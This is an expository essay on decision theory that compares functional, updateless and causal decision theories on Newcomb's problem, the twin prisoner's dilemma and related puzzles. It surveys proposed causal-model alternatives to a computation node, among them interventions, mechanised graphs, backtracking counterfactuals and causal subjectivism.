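Planning to defect is better, even though players who hear the announcement always get $99 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. A player who plans to defect gets $100 whenever "Cooperate" is written on the paper, and in those cases she hears no announcement. The readers made a better point when they said that X might be a copy of the player. If the chance of that is more than about 0.5 percent, planning to cooperate is better.

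The thread ends without a finished theory. Yudkowsky imagined a model with two layers. In the mathematical layer, the agent may reason in either direction along a link. In the physical layer, which is built on top of it, arrows run one way as usual. To consider a decision, she updates the mathematical layer first, then carries the changes over to the physical one. Anything she has learned from observing an effect of her decision stays in the physical layer. Yudkowsky could only hope that this rule was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher kept asking for an exact definition of "depends", because the theory "gives wildly different answers" under different definitions.

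One participant proposed a stricter rule, under which the agent uses only mathematical proofs, never observations, to find out which computations depend on her decision. Another replied with a game in which such an agent does badly. She picks box 0, 1 or 2, and a perfect predictor has already forecast her pick, *D*. A hidden calculation has produced a number *E*, which is also 0, 1 or 2. A screen shows the remainder when *E* − *D* is divided by 3. Her prize depends on the remainder when *E* + *D* is divided by 3: $1 for 0, $10 for 1 and $100 for 2.

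An agent who always picks the box numbered one higher than the screen shows, or box 0 if the screen shows 2, wins $100 every time. For instance, if *E* is 0, the screen shows 1 and she picks box 2. An agent who can't use the screen to learn about *E* can only guess, and wins $37 on average.

So neither banning all inference from observations nor allowing all of it gets both games right. The agent gets both right if she chooses a complete rule for responding to whatever she might see, and compares rules while treating the hidden calculation as fixed but unknown. In the first game, the best rule is to leave the thousand when she sees the million. In the second, it is to pick the number after the one on the screen.

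### Two programs for one world

In Dai's updateless theory, the agent chooses a rule in this way. She sets aside the fact that she has seen the million, so she doesn't know that exactly one of the two claims is true, and nothing connects her choice to the digit of pi.

Drescher called this elegant, but he thought the difficult step was writing the world program. In Dai's version, the predictor's simulation runs S, the agent's own decision program. Drescher wrote a rival version in which the simulation runs a separate program, S1, which in fact gives the same answers as S. If the agent supposes that S gave a different answer, S1 and the prediction stay the same, so she takes both boxes. Drescher agreed that Dai's version was correct, but he wanted to know why. He was concerned that Dai had chosen the version that already contained the desired answer.

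Dai replied that nobody has to choose. S is the agent's actual code, which searches all possible world programs for those that run that code with the agent's present memories and observations. In a puzzle, we assume that the predictor has given the agent enough evidence to know which world program it is in. Another participant said that a problem with two translations that aren't equivalent must be underspecified.

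Drescher answered that the two programs describe the same physical events and pay the same amount for whatever the agent actually does. They differ only about what would have happened if she had done something else. A decision theory is supposed to work out what would have happened from the physical facts, so he concluded that the theory, rather than the problem, was underspecified.

This objection applies to graphs as well as to programs. A modeller could draw an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction, or could leave out the arrow and give the prediction its own node, and any record of past games would be consistent with both graphs. Yudkowsky's calculator argument favours the arrow, but it depends on not having run the two programs. Someone who had not run them would expect their answers to match, even if they knew both programs completely.

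An agent with enough computing power could run the predictor's program before choosing. Drescher posed this as a problem in April 2010, calling it "agent simulates predictor", and credited Dai and others with similar cases. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, supposing that she chooses differently doesn't change what she believes about it. She therefore treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. A simpler predictor who can tell that she reasons this way leaves the opaque box empty, so she does worse than an agent who couldn't have calculated the prediction. A defender of the updateless theory said that the prediction doesn't depend on her decision. Drescher agreed that it doesn't in the theory's sense of "depend", but he questioned whether that was the right sense to use in making decisions.

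Yudkowsky remarked that the trouble with logical uncertainty is that it goes away if you analyse it enough. If dependence between computations is relative to what the agent has worked out so far, that dependence also goes away with enough analysis.

### When do two systems compute the same function?

FDT's definition of subjunctive dependence requires two systems to compute the same function and does not mention inference. The agent's decision function and the function that gives the digits of pi are plainly different, so the definition rules out subjunctive dependence between the agent's decision and a digit of pi. But the definition needs an account of when two functions are the same.

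In his exchange with Dai, Drescher noted that there is a lot of room for interpretation. Two programs can count as equivalent even if they use different methods and disagree on inputs that never come up, as long as they give the same answers under some way of matching the inputs and outputs of one with those of the other.

The philosopher Will MacAskill illustrates the problem with a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions. If it means the opposite there, they compute the same function. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case, so which function it computes depends on how people interpret the sign. MacAskill doubts that what an agent ought to do can depend on such a convention.

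A functional theorist can reply that the convention makes no difference to the graph. The node for the product has an arrow to each display, and the equation for the foreign display adds the minus sign. Someone who reads one display can work out the other, whatever the signs mean. This is a good reply, but it replaces the requirement that the two systems compute literally the same function with the requirement that a single result determines both outputs by some rule. Without a limit on the rules, almost anything qualifies, because one can always write a rule that converts one event into another after both have happened. The modeller must at least be able to state the rule before knowing either result.

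Agreement on a single input is also too weak a condition. A machine that always prints "cooperate" gives the same answer as a careful reasoner who cooperates, but it would have printed the same thing if she had decided to defect. Requiring agreement on every possible input is too strong, because two players may reason identically about small sums and differently about large ones, and this difference shouldn't matter in a game for $99. The definition leaves open how much agreement is enough.

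MacAskill's other objection concerns predictors who don't simulate anyone. Suppose that a physical condition, S, tends to make people take one box and also leads to money being in the opaque box. As in the gum case, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S leads to the money through another agent, who checks people for S and fills the box for those S will cause to take only one. Because someone is now making a prediction, MacAskill expects a functional decision theorist to switch to one box, although little else has changed.

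*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT would not switch, because the agent's decision and the prediction don't depend on the same function. A predictor who only looks for S isn't computing the agent's decision function, so the agent should take both boxes in both versions.

The reply is consistent with the definition, but many realistic predictors look for signs of how people will choose and don't work through anyone's reasoning. Against such a predictor, FDT recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, so people who follow FDT mostly leave with only $1,000.

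S could be anything from a single gene, through a detailed personality profile, to a complete record of the agent's brain from which the predictor calculates what she will do. Somewhere along this range, FDT's advice changes from two boxes to one. If the agent is only unsure which kind of predictor she faces, she can compare expected payoffs. Let *s* be the probability that the predictor has worked through her decision without error, and suppose that otherwise the prediction comes from a sign that her decision doesn't affect. Taking one box is then better by $1,000,000*s* − $1,000, so it is the better choice whenever *s* exceeds 0.1 percent. The problem is harder when she knows exactly what the predictor did but it is still unclear whether that counts as computing her decision function.

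### How much does the supposition cover?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects more to how much the agent has to suppose than to the idea of a shared function. On his reading, an agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended an act, rather than what would happen if she chose it. That supposition covers everyone who has ever followed FDT in the same situation.

His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, there is a significant chance that the man would never have been born. So FDT recommends having children, which makes him miserable.

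Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 90, and never having existed 0. Let *s* be the probability that his father decided by the same function, and suppose that he would certainly exist if his father decided in some other way. Remaining childless is then worth 100(1 − *s*) and having children 90, so FDT recommends having children if *s* is more than 10 percent. CDT recommends remaining childless whatever *s* is, because he already exists.

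One reply in the comments on Schwarz's post is that father and son faced different problems. The son's reason for having children was that his own existence seemed to depend on the choice, and the father had no such reason unless he believed the same about the grandfather. If every man in the line had this reason, the line could have no beginning. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the son has reason to *believe* his father faced the same choice. He asked for a proper application of the theory instead of remarks about "entangled" decisions.

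Another reader called the comparison with CDT unfair because a son who follows FDT risks his existence by remaining childless, while one who follows CDT risks nothing. That may excuse FDT's poor result, but it doesn't show that the son should have children.

If the father's problem includes his belief about the grandfather, he and his son probably faced different problems, and the son can remain childless. If the problem was simply whether to have children at the cost of one's happiness, they faced the same one. FDT has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Drescher's explanation of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness when the two players' payoffs differ in size.

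### Supposing that mathematics is different

All these methods ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it doesn't return. Schwarz would have preferred the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which describes something possible. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar proposal, and they present the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as the main open question for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein also regard such a theory as still missing.

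Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal theorist is no better off, because she imagines her body doing one thing while her decision function returns another. Schwarz denies this. When he considers taking one box, he also imagines his decision function returning "one box". He could have been a person with a different function, and the predictor could have been wrong about him, so he isn't imagining anything impossible.

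Schwarz has a more specific worry about how mathematicians treat impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept each step as something that would be true if there were a largest prime. By this standard, if FDT recommended taking two boxes when it in fact recommends one, anything would be true, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

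But mathematicians don't always reason like this. A participant in the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* gives the example of the Taniyama conjecture. Mathematicians regarded it as a discovery that the conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem, even though they didn't yet know whether the conjecture was true. Nobody would regard it as a discovery that the theorem follows from 2 = 1, although that implication is just as valid. The example shows that people can reason selectively from a mathematical statement whose truth is in doubt, but not how to reason from one they know to be false.

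Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. When the agent supposes that the function returns something other than its actual output, she presumably remains certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, which imply that it doesn't. Yudkowsky had already accepted a similar incoherence for anyone who is uncertain about a calculation. It matters more here because Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Joyce's theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes an act.

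Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty with explanations that rely on mathematics. Some species of cicada emerge every 13 or 17 years, and one explanation is that prime-numbered cycles coincide less often with those of other species. This seems to imply that if 13 hadn't been prime, the cicadas wouldn't have evolved a 13-year cycle. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley evaluate such conditionals with structural equations like those in causal models. They change one mathematical fact, hold fixed as much of the rest of mathematics as they can without contradiction, and work out what would change in the physical world.

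Their work shows that intervening on mathematics isn't unique to decision theory. But the modeller still has to choose what to hold fixed, such as what 12 would be if 13 were 2 × 6. In the cicada case, any choice that makes 13 composite and leaves the biology alone gives the same verdict, but in a decision the verdict often depends on what is held fixed.

The question arises even in simple multiplication. Suppose that 678 × 987 were 669168 instead of 669186, and that a third calculator is working out 678 × 988. If we hold its correct answer fixed at 669864, the two products no longer differ by 678. If we keep the difference of 678, the third calculator shows 669846, and by the same reasoning every other multiple of 678 changes too, including 678 × 1. The modeller has to limit which products change, and the rules of arithmetic don't determine where to set that limit.

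Schwarz raises the same question about decisions. Suppose FDT in fact returns one act for one problem and another act for a second. When the agent supposes that FDT returns a different act for the first problem, does FDT's answer to the second stay the same? If not, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the advantages of doing something different in the second.

A reader of his post gave a practical example of this worry. An airliner has three identical autopilots, and a circuit carries out any command that at least two of them give, so that a cosmic ray striking one of them can't misdirect the plane. Under CDT, each autopilot holds the other two fixed and finds that its own command makes no difference as long as those two agree. Schwarz found this perplexing, at least at first glance, when he imagined three human pilots voting in the same way. Under FDT, each autopilot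 supposes that all three give the same command, which seems right. But this supposition also covers earlier moments, because the same program has been running many times a second in nearly identical circumstances. If it had been giving a different command all along, the plane wouldn't be where the instruments show it to be.

A functional theorist can answer that the instrument readings change from moment to moment, and that the autopilot varies only its output for the present readings. But if each autopilot has its own sensors, their readings will differ slightly even at the same moment. The supposition must then cover the slightly different readings of the other two autopilots, but not the slightly different readings of a second ago. Holding the past fixed would separate the two, but it would also hold fixed the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

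## Can a causal model manage without a node for the computation?

The computation node gives the answers many people want in Newcomb's problem and the gum case. But an agent who uses it has to suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result, and there is no settled account of such suppositions. A model built only from ordinary causes would avoid this problem. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such models, or methods that could serve the same purpose. They have placed the choice earlier, treated the agent's options as interventions, given her decision rule its own variable, added a link that isn't causal, changed the background conditions instead of the laws, and redefined causation itself.

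A good substitute for the computation node should still advise chewing the gum and should also handle a predictor who never examines the agent. Suppose engineers on two planets, who have never been in contact, happen to design machines with the same decision procedure. Andy is one of these machines, and the predictor has access only to the other, his double. She offers the double a choice of boxes and puts the million in Andy's opaque box if and only if the double takes one. Andy has read both designs and knows that a fault makes the two machines choose differently once in a hundred times. With a computation node above both machines, taking one box is worth $990,000 to him and taking two is worth $11,000.

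### Placing the choice earlier

In *Decision theory*, a forum post of 2009, Anna Salamon asks which node of a causal graph an agent should set when she considers what she could do. She describes three candidates:

- the act itself, as in CDT
- the agent's *innards*, meaning the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions
- the output of her algorithm, as in TDT

An agent who sets her innards needs no node for a computation. If the predictor scans her brain, the arrows run like this:

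- innards → choice → payoff
- innards → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

If she sets her innards to the kind that take one box, the predictor's scan will probably detect them, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking two has an expected value of $11,000. She also chews the gum. The gene may influence her innards, but surgery on them removes that influence, just as surgery on the act would. Moving the surgery one step back, from the act to the innards, is therefore enough to recommend both taking one box and chewing the gum.

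However, if the predictor scans the agent at seven and she chooses at eight, the prediction depends on her internal state at seven, and her state at eight has no effect on it. If she instead sets what her state was at seven, she is supposing a different past, as Drescher did in the raised-hand example.

This approach gives Andy the wrong answer about his double. His innards have no effect on a machine on another planet, so setting them leaves the contents of his box unchanged, and he takes both boxes. Salamon draws the same contrast for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent who sets her innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards will physically cause the other player to cooperate. An agent who sets her algorithm's output also cooperates with a player who can't scan her, if she thinks they are likely enough to run the same algorithm.

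The two approaches can also differ when the predictor does look at the agent. A reader of the post imagined a predictor who checks only the colour of a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot marks people with a mental fault that makes them answer "one box" to every question. Everyone else has a blue dot and has always taken both boxes. The reader thought that agents of all three kinds should take both. That is right if a gene produces the dot and the fault separately. But if the fault itself produces the dot, an agent who sets her innards should prefer the faulty ones, because they would have turned the dot red and the predictor would have filled the box. An agent who sets her algorithm's output would still take both boxes, because the colour of the dot doesn't depend on what a working procedure returns.

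Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar graph from within CDT, after almost thirty years as a two-boxer. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), he explains his idea with Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, which he thinks makes the point better than Newcomb's problem. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. You already know that at noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't sincerely form the intention.

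Spohn answers that a decision and an act are different events. The decision can come much earlier, and it can have effects of its own. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and, twelve hours later, the drinking. You decide to drink because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, and at noon you drink without reconsidering. His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same form:

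- decision → choice → payoff
- decision → prediction → payoff

This is much like Fiona's graph, except that here "decision" means an event in the agent's mind, not the result of a calculation. Every arrow represents ordinary causation and runs forwards in time, so a causal theorist can accept the advice to take one box.

Spohn also explains that if a modeller leaves out the decision, the choice and the prediction remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. By the usual rule, the arrow would follow the order of events, from the prediction to the choice. But CDT cuts all arrows into the choice, which would remove every trace of the common cause. Spohn therefore draws a "shadow arrow" from the choice to the prediction, although it points backwards in time. It means that an omitted decision causes both, not that the choice causes the prediction. With this arrow in the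 smaller graph, CDT recommends taking one box. Drescher's if-timelessly conditional has much the same effect, because it also goes back from the act to the decision.

Spohn doesn't draw a shadow arrow wherever he finds a correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he recommends smoking to someone who has the desire. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he advises against both smoking and having the desire.

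Spohn's solution requires the agent to have decided before the predictor made the forecast. In most versions of the story, the agent hears about the boxes only when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The idea resembles McCluskey's suggestion that people choose before they notice that they have chosen, and it is plausible for an agent whose consistent habits the predictor has observed. It doesn't help Andy, whose decision has no effect on his double however early he makes it. Spohn therefore keeps Drescher's advice to act for the sake of the million, but only where the decision helped cause the million to be there.

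### Treating the options as interventions

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT comes from a confusion about what the agent should condition on. It could be an event, such as taking one box, or an action to bring that event about. In their framework the action gets its own variable, called an intervention, and the graph looks like this:

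- intervention → choice → payoff
- state of mind → choice
- state of mind → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

Nothing in the graph causes the intervention, so by the Markov condition it is independent of the agent's state of mind and of the contents of the box. The box is equally likely to be full whether she intervenes to take one box or both, so she takes both.

Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, explains why this appeals to causal theorists. They can use EDT's formula and still get CDT's answer, as long as the "news" is about the intervention and not the act. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, makes the related formal point that one can treat the probabilities after an intervention as a kind of conditional probability.

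According to Meek and Glymour, whom Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, causal and evidential theorists use the same decision rule but disagree about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides, as causal theorists think it does. An agent who thinks her choice will come from her state of mind, as everyone else's does, should condition on the act and take one box.

An agent could be unsure whether she is intervening. Let *i* be her probability that she is, and suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about people who aren't intervening. If she averages the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the expected payoff from taking one box is $979,000 − $980,000*i* higher than from taking both. She should then take one box unless she is more than about 99.9 percent sure that she is intervening. But this average may not be the right way to handle her uncertainty.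 Stern (2019) argues that the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework fails, and proposes a different extension.

*Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a post on Schwarz's blog, raises two objections to treating a choice as an intervention. The first is that an intervention that nothing else causes looks like an act of free will outside the ordinary course of nature. Robots face decisions, yet almost nobody thinks they have free will of this kind. The second objection supposes that random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are independent of her state of mind, as an intervention should be, but the value of *choosing* one box can't be the value of a muscle twitch that happens to produce the same movement. The same problem arises if we imagine that an intruder seizes her arm, since what would happen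 then is clear but doesn't tell us about her choice.

So this strategy keeps only the causal part of Drescher's relation. It accepts "if I took both boxes, I would have the thousand" but rejects "if I took both boxes, the million would be gone". It works well for the gum case and also handles correlations with a less familiar origin. In one of Stern's examples, Muggsy lives on a planet where two separate genes make people short. One also causes lung cancer, and the other inclines people to smoke. Smoking is harmless. Muggsy knows that he is short, would find smoking unpleasant, and dreads cancer.

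Suppose each gene occurs independently in 10 percent of people, and that people are short if and only if they have at least one of them. Suppose also that 90 percent of people with the smoking gene smoke, and 10 percent of people without it. Then Muggsy's probability of having the cancer gene is:

- if he conditions on smoking: about 18 percent
- if he conditions on abstaining: about 90 percent
- if he intervenes either way: about 53 percent

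If he doesn't have the smoking gene, the cancer gene must have made him short. EDT therefore advises him to smoke, although smoking would do him no good. The interventionist advises him to abstain, because intervening gives no evidence about which gene he has.

### Evidence about the outcome of a choice

The Markov condition no longer guarantees this independence if the agent has evidence about the effects of her own choice. Stern calls such a choice *exotic*. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle shows you the result of a future medical test, in which your lungs are black. On some versions of CDT, you may as well smoke, since your lungs will be black anyway. On others, smoking would still make cancer more likely.

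Hitchcock also revisits Meek and Glymour's proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Stern reports that Hitchcock thinks a causal model should make explicit both its causal assumptions and the question the agent is asking. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock and Stern each depart from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) stresses that the Markov condition does not require an agent with exotic evidence to treat her intervention as independent of what it doesn't cause.

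In Drescher's example with the distant digit of pi, if the graph includes a node for the computation, an agent who sees the million has seen an effect of her own decision. Her evidence is therefore exotic in Stern's sense, even though it concerns the present, and conditioning on it made the digit seem to depend on her decision.

An interventionist without the node doesn't have this problem, because on her graph her act doesn't affect what is in the box. She leaves the small box alone when it holds an invoice but takes it when it holds cash, whereas Drescher would leave the cash.

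### Giving the decision rule its own variable

*Mechanised causal graphs* add a parent to each variable, which determines how that variable responds to its other causes. The parent of a choice is the agent's decision rule. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli draw Newcomb's problem with these arrows:

- decision rule → choice → payoff
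- decision rule → way of predicting → prediction → payoff

They can then describe a decision theory by saying whether it conditions or intervenes, and on which variable. CDT intervenes on the choice. *Updateless* CDT intervenes on the decision rule and ignores what the agent has observed, as Dai's theory does. FDT does the same, but on a graph whose arrows can represent logical as well as physical dependence. MacDermott and his colleagues compare six theories on three problems. The last is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code:

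| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT, using observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT agrees with FDT about both kinds of boxes, and it uses only physical causes. The two theories differ about the twin because their proponents imagine a change in the agent's policy differently. An updateless causal theorist imagines that only the agent's copy of the program had compiled differently, in which case her twin would act as before. A functional theorist imagines a change in the code's result, as if the same source code had compiled differently everywhere, so her twin would change too.

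The computation node can also matter in Newcomb's problem, although the table might suggest that it matters only when two players think alike. Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor in this version responds to the agent's own decision rule. If she studies Andy's double instead, the problem becomes the twin dilemma with a different payoff, and an updateless causal theorist takes both boxes.

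Updateless CDT covers fewer cases than FDT, but experimenters could in principle find its probabilities by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording how much each agent wins. MacDermott and his colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would follow if source code compiled differently everywhere.

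They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute. It conditions on the decision rule instead of intervening on it, so it needs only observed correlations, and it matches FDT in every row of the three problems. They acknowledge that it seems to differ from FDT on cases like the smoking lesion, whose definition philosophers question. With the gum, for example, if the gene influences people's decision rules, a rule that recommends chewing is evidence of the gene, so updateless EDT advises the agent to abstain. It therefore doesn't keep Drescher's distinction between a correlation and a relation that should guide a choice.

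### Adding a link that isn't causal

A modeller could leave every causal arrow in place and add a second kind of connection. The philosopher Roland Poellinger proposed non-causal links for Newcomb's problem. In the simplest graph with such a link, the choice and the prediction each influence the payoff, and an undirected line joins them:

- choice → payoff
- prediction → payoff
- choice — prediction

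The line between choice and prediction needs its own rule, because Pearl's surgery on the choice changes only what lies downstream of it. Under such a rule, setting the agent's choice could also change the prediction to match, with a probability equal to the predictor's reliability. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The same kind of line can join Andy's choice to his double's, although the two machines have no common physical origin.

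An undirected line of this kind represents symmetry better than an arrow does. In the example of two players whose moves match 80 percent of the time, each player could get Drescher's advice only by drawing an arrow out of her own decision. With an undirected line, both players can get that advice from one graph without creating a causal loop.

The line lacks a reason for its position. Chewing gum is correlated with the gene, and a line between them would carry a change in the act to the gene. A modeller who draws a line for every correlation gets EDT's advice, and one who draws none gets CDT's. McCluskey's demand for a rule that picks out the right correlations therefore applies to the line, just as it did to Drescher's relation. The line also has to end at the right place. If it ends at the movement of the arm, an intruder who forces the agent to take one box would, in the model, thereby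 fill that box.

The calculator example suggests a rule that gives the right answers here. The modeller draws a line between two results only if they would remain correlated for someone who had inspected everything physical about their starting points. This rule joins Andy's decision to his double's and leaves out the gum and the gene. But the same test also justifies the computation node, so the line is another notation for the same dependence.

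### Changing the background instead of the laws

In his raised-hand example, Drescher held the laws fixed and let the past vary. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general method for doing this in a causal model. An intervention replaces one of the model's equations and keeps its background variables, such as the gardener's mood. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations and changes the background variables to make the supposition true.

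Their example has three variables:

- X ← *u*₁
- Y ← X + *u*₂
- Z ← X + Y + *u*₃

Suppose X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2. Then *u*₁ is 1, *u*₂ is 1 and *u*₃ is −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z would have been 3. Backtracking allows many answers, because different changes to the background make Y equal 3:

| Change to the background | X | Y | Z |
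|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₂ becomes 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *u*₁ becomes 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ both become 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among them, a modeller must say which changes keep the imagined world closest to the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave the measure of closeness open, since the best one may depend on the purpose. They don't intend backtracking to replace intervention.

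They developed the method for explanation and diagnosis, but one can apply it to Newcomb's problem. Let an agent's disposition depend on *u*₁. Her choice follows her disposition unless a slip, *u*₂, reverses it. The predictor reads her disposition without error. Suppose she is disposed to take both boxes, takes both, and gets $1,000. If she had taken only the opaque box, one of two things could have been different:

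- Her disposition was different, so the predictor filled the box and she gets $1,000,000.
- She slipped at the last moment, so the box is still empty and she gets nothing.

Both stories obey all the equations. Drescher tells the first and a two-boxer tells the second. Suppose that half of all agents have each disposition and that 1 percent of them slip. If the modeller weights the two stories by how often each occurs, the box is full in 99 percent of the cases where an agent takes one box, which matches EDT's figures. If she always prefers the slip, because it is the later change, she gets CDT's advice. The method therefore makes Drescher's supposition precise, but the dispute about Newcomb's problem becomes a dispute about which story is closer.

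Backtracking can also make something that plainly isn't a cause count as one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Suppose that in the closest situation where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't throw either. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy hadn't thrown, so his throw counts as a cause of its breaking. The gum case has the same form when the modeller imagines that someone who abstained would have lacked the gene.

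*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) addresses this kind of excess. Full backtracking may change background factors that have nothing to do with making the supposition true. The paper proposes that the modeller specify a *scope*, the set of background factors that may change, and then a separate rule for how they change. An agent who let her disposition vary but held her genes fixed would take one box and chew the gum.

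This gives the answers many people want, but only because the modeller has chosen the scope that produces them. A scope clearly records which facts are left out, but it doesn't provide a way to choose them. Drescher's metacircular theory tried to let the agent work out which facts to leave out, but it had no starting point for doing so.

Of all these strategies, backtracking is closest to what Drescher said about the raised hand, and it has the same difficulties. It gives the wrong advice in Kment's second bet, which concerns what the laws guarantee given yesterday's *actual* state. It also doesn't help Andy, because the two engineers' designs have separate backgrounds. If Andy had taken one box, something about his own design or circumstances would have been different, but the machine on the other planet need not have been different. For that machine to choose differently too, Andy has to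 vary the result of the procedure they share.

### Letting choice define causation

Huw Price proposes to change the meaning of the arrows. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, ask whether a causal connection between two things makes it rational to do one for the sake of the other, or whether the rationality of doing so makes the connection causal. They call the first view *objectivism* and the second *subjectivism*, and they favour subjectivism.

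Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Someone objects that the bill is either already in the envelope or not, so saying "Click!" is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett replied that it would be rational to go on saying it. In 1954 he called the connection "quasi-causal", because causes come before their effects. Ten years later he was willing to call it backward causation. They turn the case into a Newcomb problem by charging the man twopence each time he says the word.

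They then pose a dilemma for the two-boxer. If she defines causation without mentioning rational choice, for instance by requiring causes to come before their effects, she must explain why a rational person should respect that requirement when people who ignore it do better. If she instead defines a cause as whatever a rational agent may use as a means, CDT gives no guidance in Newcomb's problem, because nobody can say what causes what until they have settled which choice is rational.

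On a subjectivist's graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow can run from the choice to the prediction:

- choice → prediction → contents of the box → payoff
- choice → payoff

Ordinary surgery on the choice now leads to taking one box. The graph looks like Spohn's reduced graph, but the arrow to the prediction is there because taking one box is a good way to get the million, not because it reflects some earlier cause.

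Price and Liu decide where such arrows go by asking who would end up better off over a long series of cases. People who quit smoking to avoid evidence that they have a gene have it just as often as smokers do, so quitting doesn't help and there is no arrow. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get rich, so there is an arrow. By this test, Andy's choice also causes his double's, because machines like Andy that take one box usually find it full. The two players whose choices match 80 percent of the time can each draw an arrow from their own decision, since a relation that depends on an agent's deliberation may differ between agents.

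Price and Liu support the proposal with an analogy. If you know that a coin is fair, you should normally be 50 percent confident that it will land heads. But if a reliable crystal ball shows it landing tails, you should expect tails. Lewis treated the crystal ball as an exception to the rule that confidence should follow chance. The philosopher Ned Hall said that the coin's chances were strange. Neither would accept an even bet on heads. Price and Liu think that a two-boxer resembles someone who would take that bet, because she follows a generally good rule in a case where she can see that it leads to losses.

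Subjectivism keeps what Drescher thought most important about his relation, that it is fit to guide a choice. But it gives up his use of the relation to explain why it is rational to take one box. If the arrow from the choice to the prediction means only that taking one box is a rational way to get the million, the arrow can't also explain why taking one box is rational. For that, Price and Liu rely instead on the greater riches of one-boxers.

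### The causalist's reply

Causal theorists answer that the appeal to riches confuses two kinds of control. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow asks you to choose between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Yesterday a perfect predictor forecast your choice. She put $100 in each box if she foresaw Lefty, and $10 in each if she foresaw Righty.

EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an agent who follows it would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. CDT values the boxes equally, because their contents are the same. Gallow grants that it feels as though you should take Lefty, but he attributes the feeling to an illusion. Leaning towards Lefty can make you more confident that the boxes hold $100, but it can't change what they hold. A friend who sees $100 in both boxes would think you were wasting any money you paid to take Lefty.

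The same distinction weakens the analogy with the crystal ball. A two-boxer takes the evidence into account when she forms her beliefs. If she expects to take both boxes, she also expects the opaque one to be empty, and she will bet on that. Her alleged mistake is about what she can bring about, whereas someone who takes an even bet on heads after seeing the coin land tails is mistaken about what to believe. The analogy doesn't show that having evidence of an outcome must mean having influence over it.

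Subjectivists won't accept the word "illusion". Gallow stipulates that you have no control over the contents, and Price and Liu would ask why control in that sense should matter to someone who always ends up with $10 when she could have had $100. Drescher would add that the friend knows what is in the boxes but not what would have been in them if you had chosen differently. Gallow's case doesn't refute either reply, but it shows that both sides can agree about the winnings and still disagree about whether the choice produced them.

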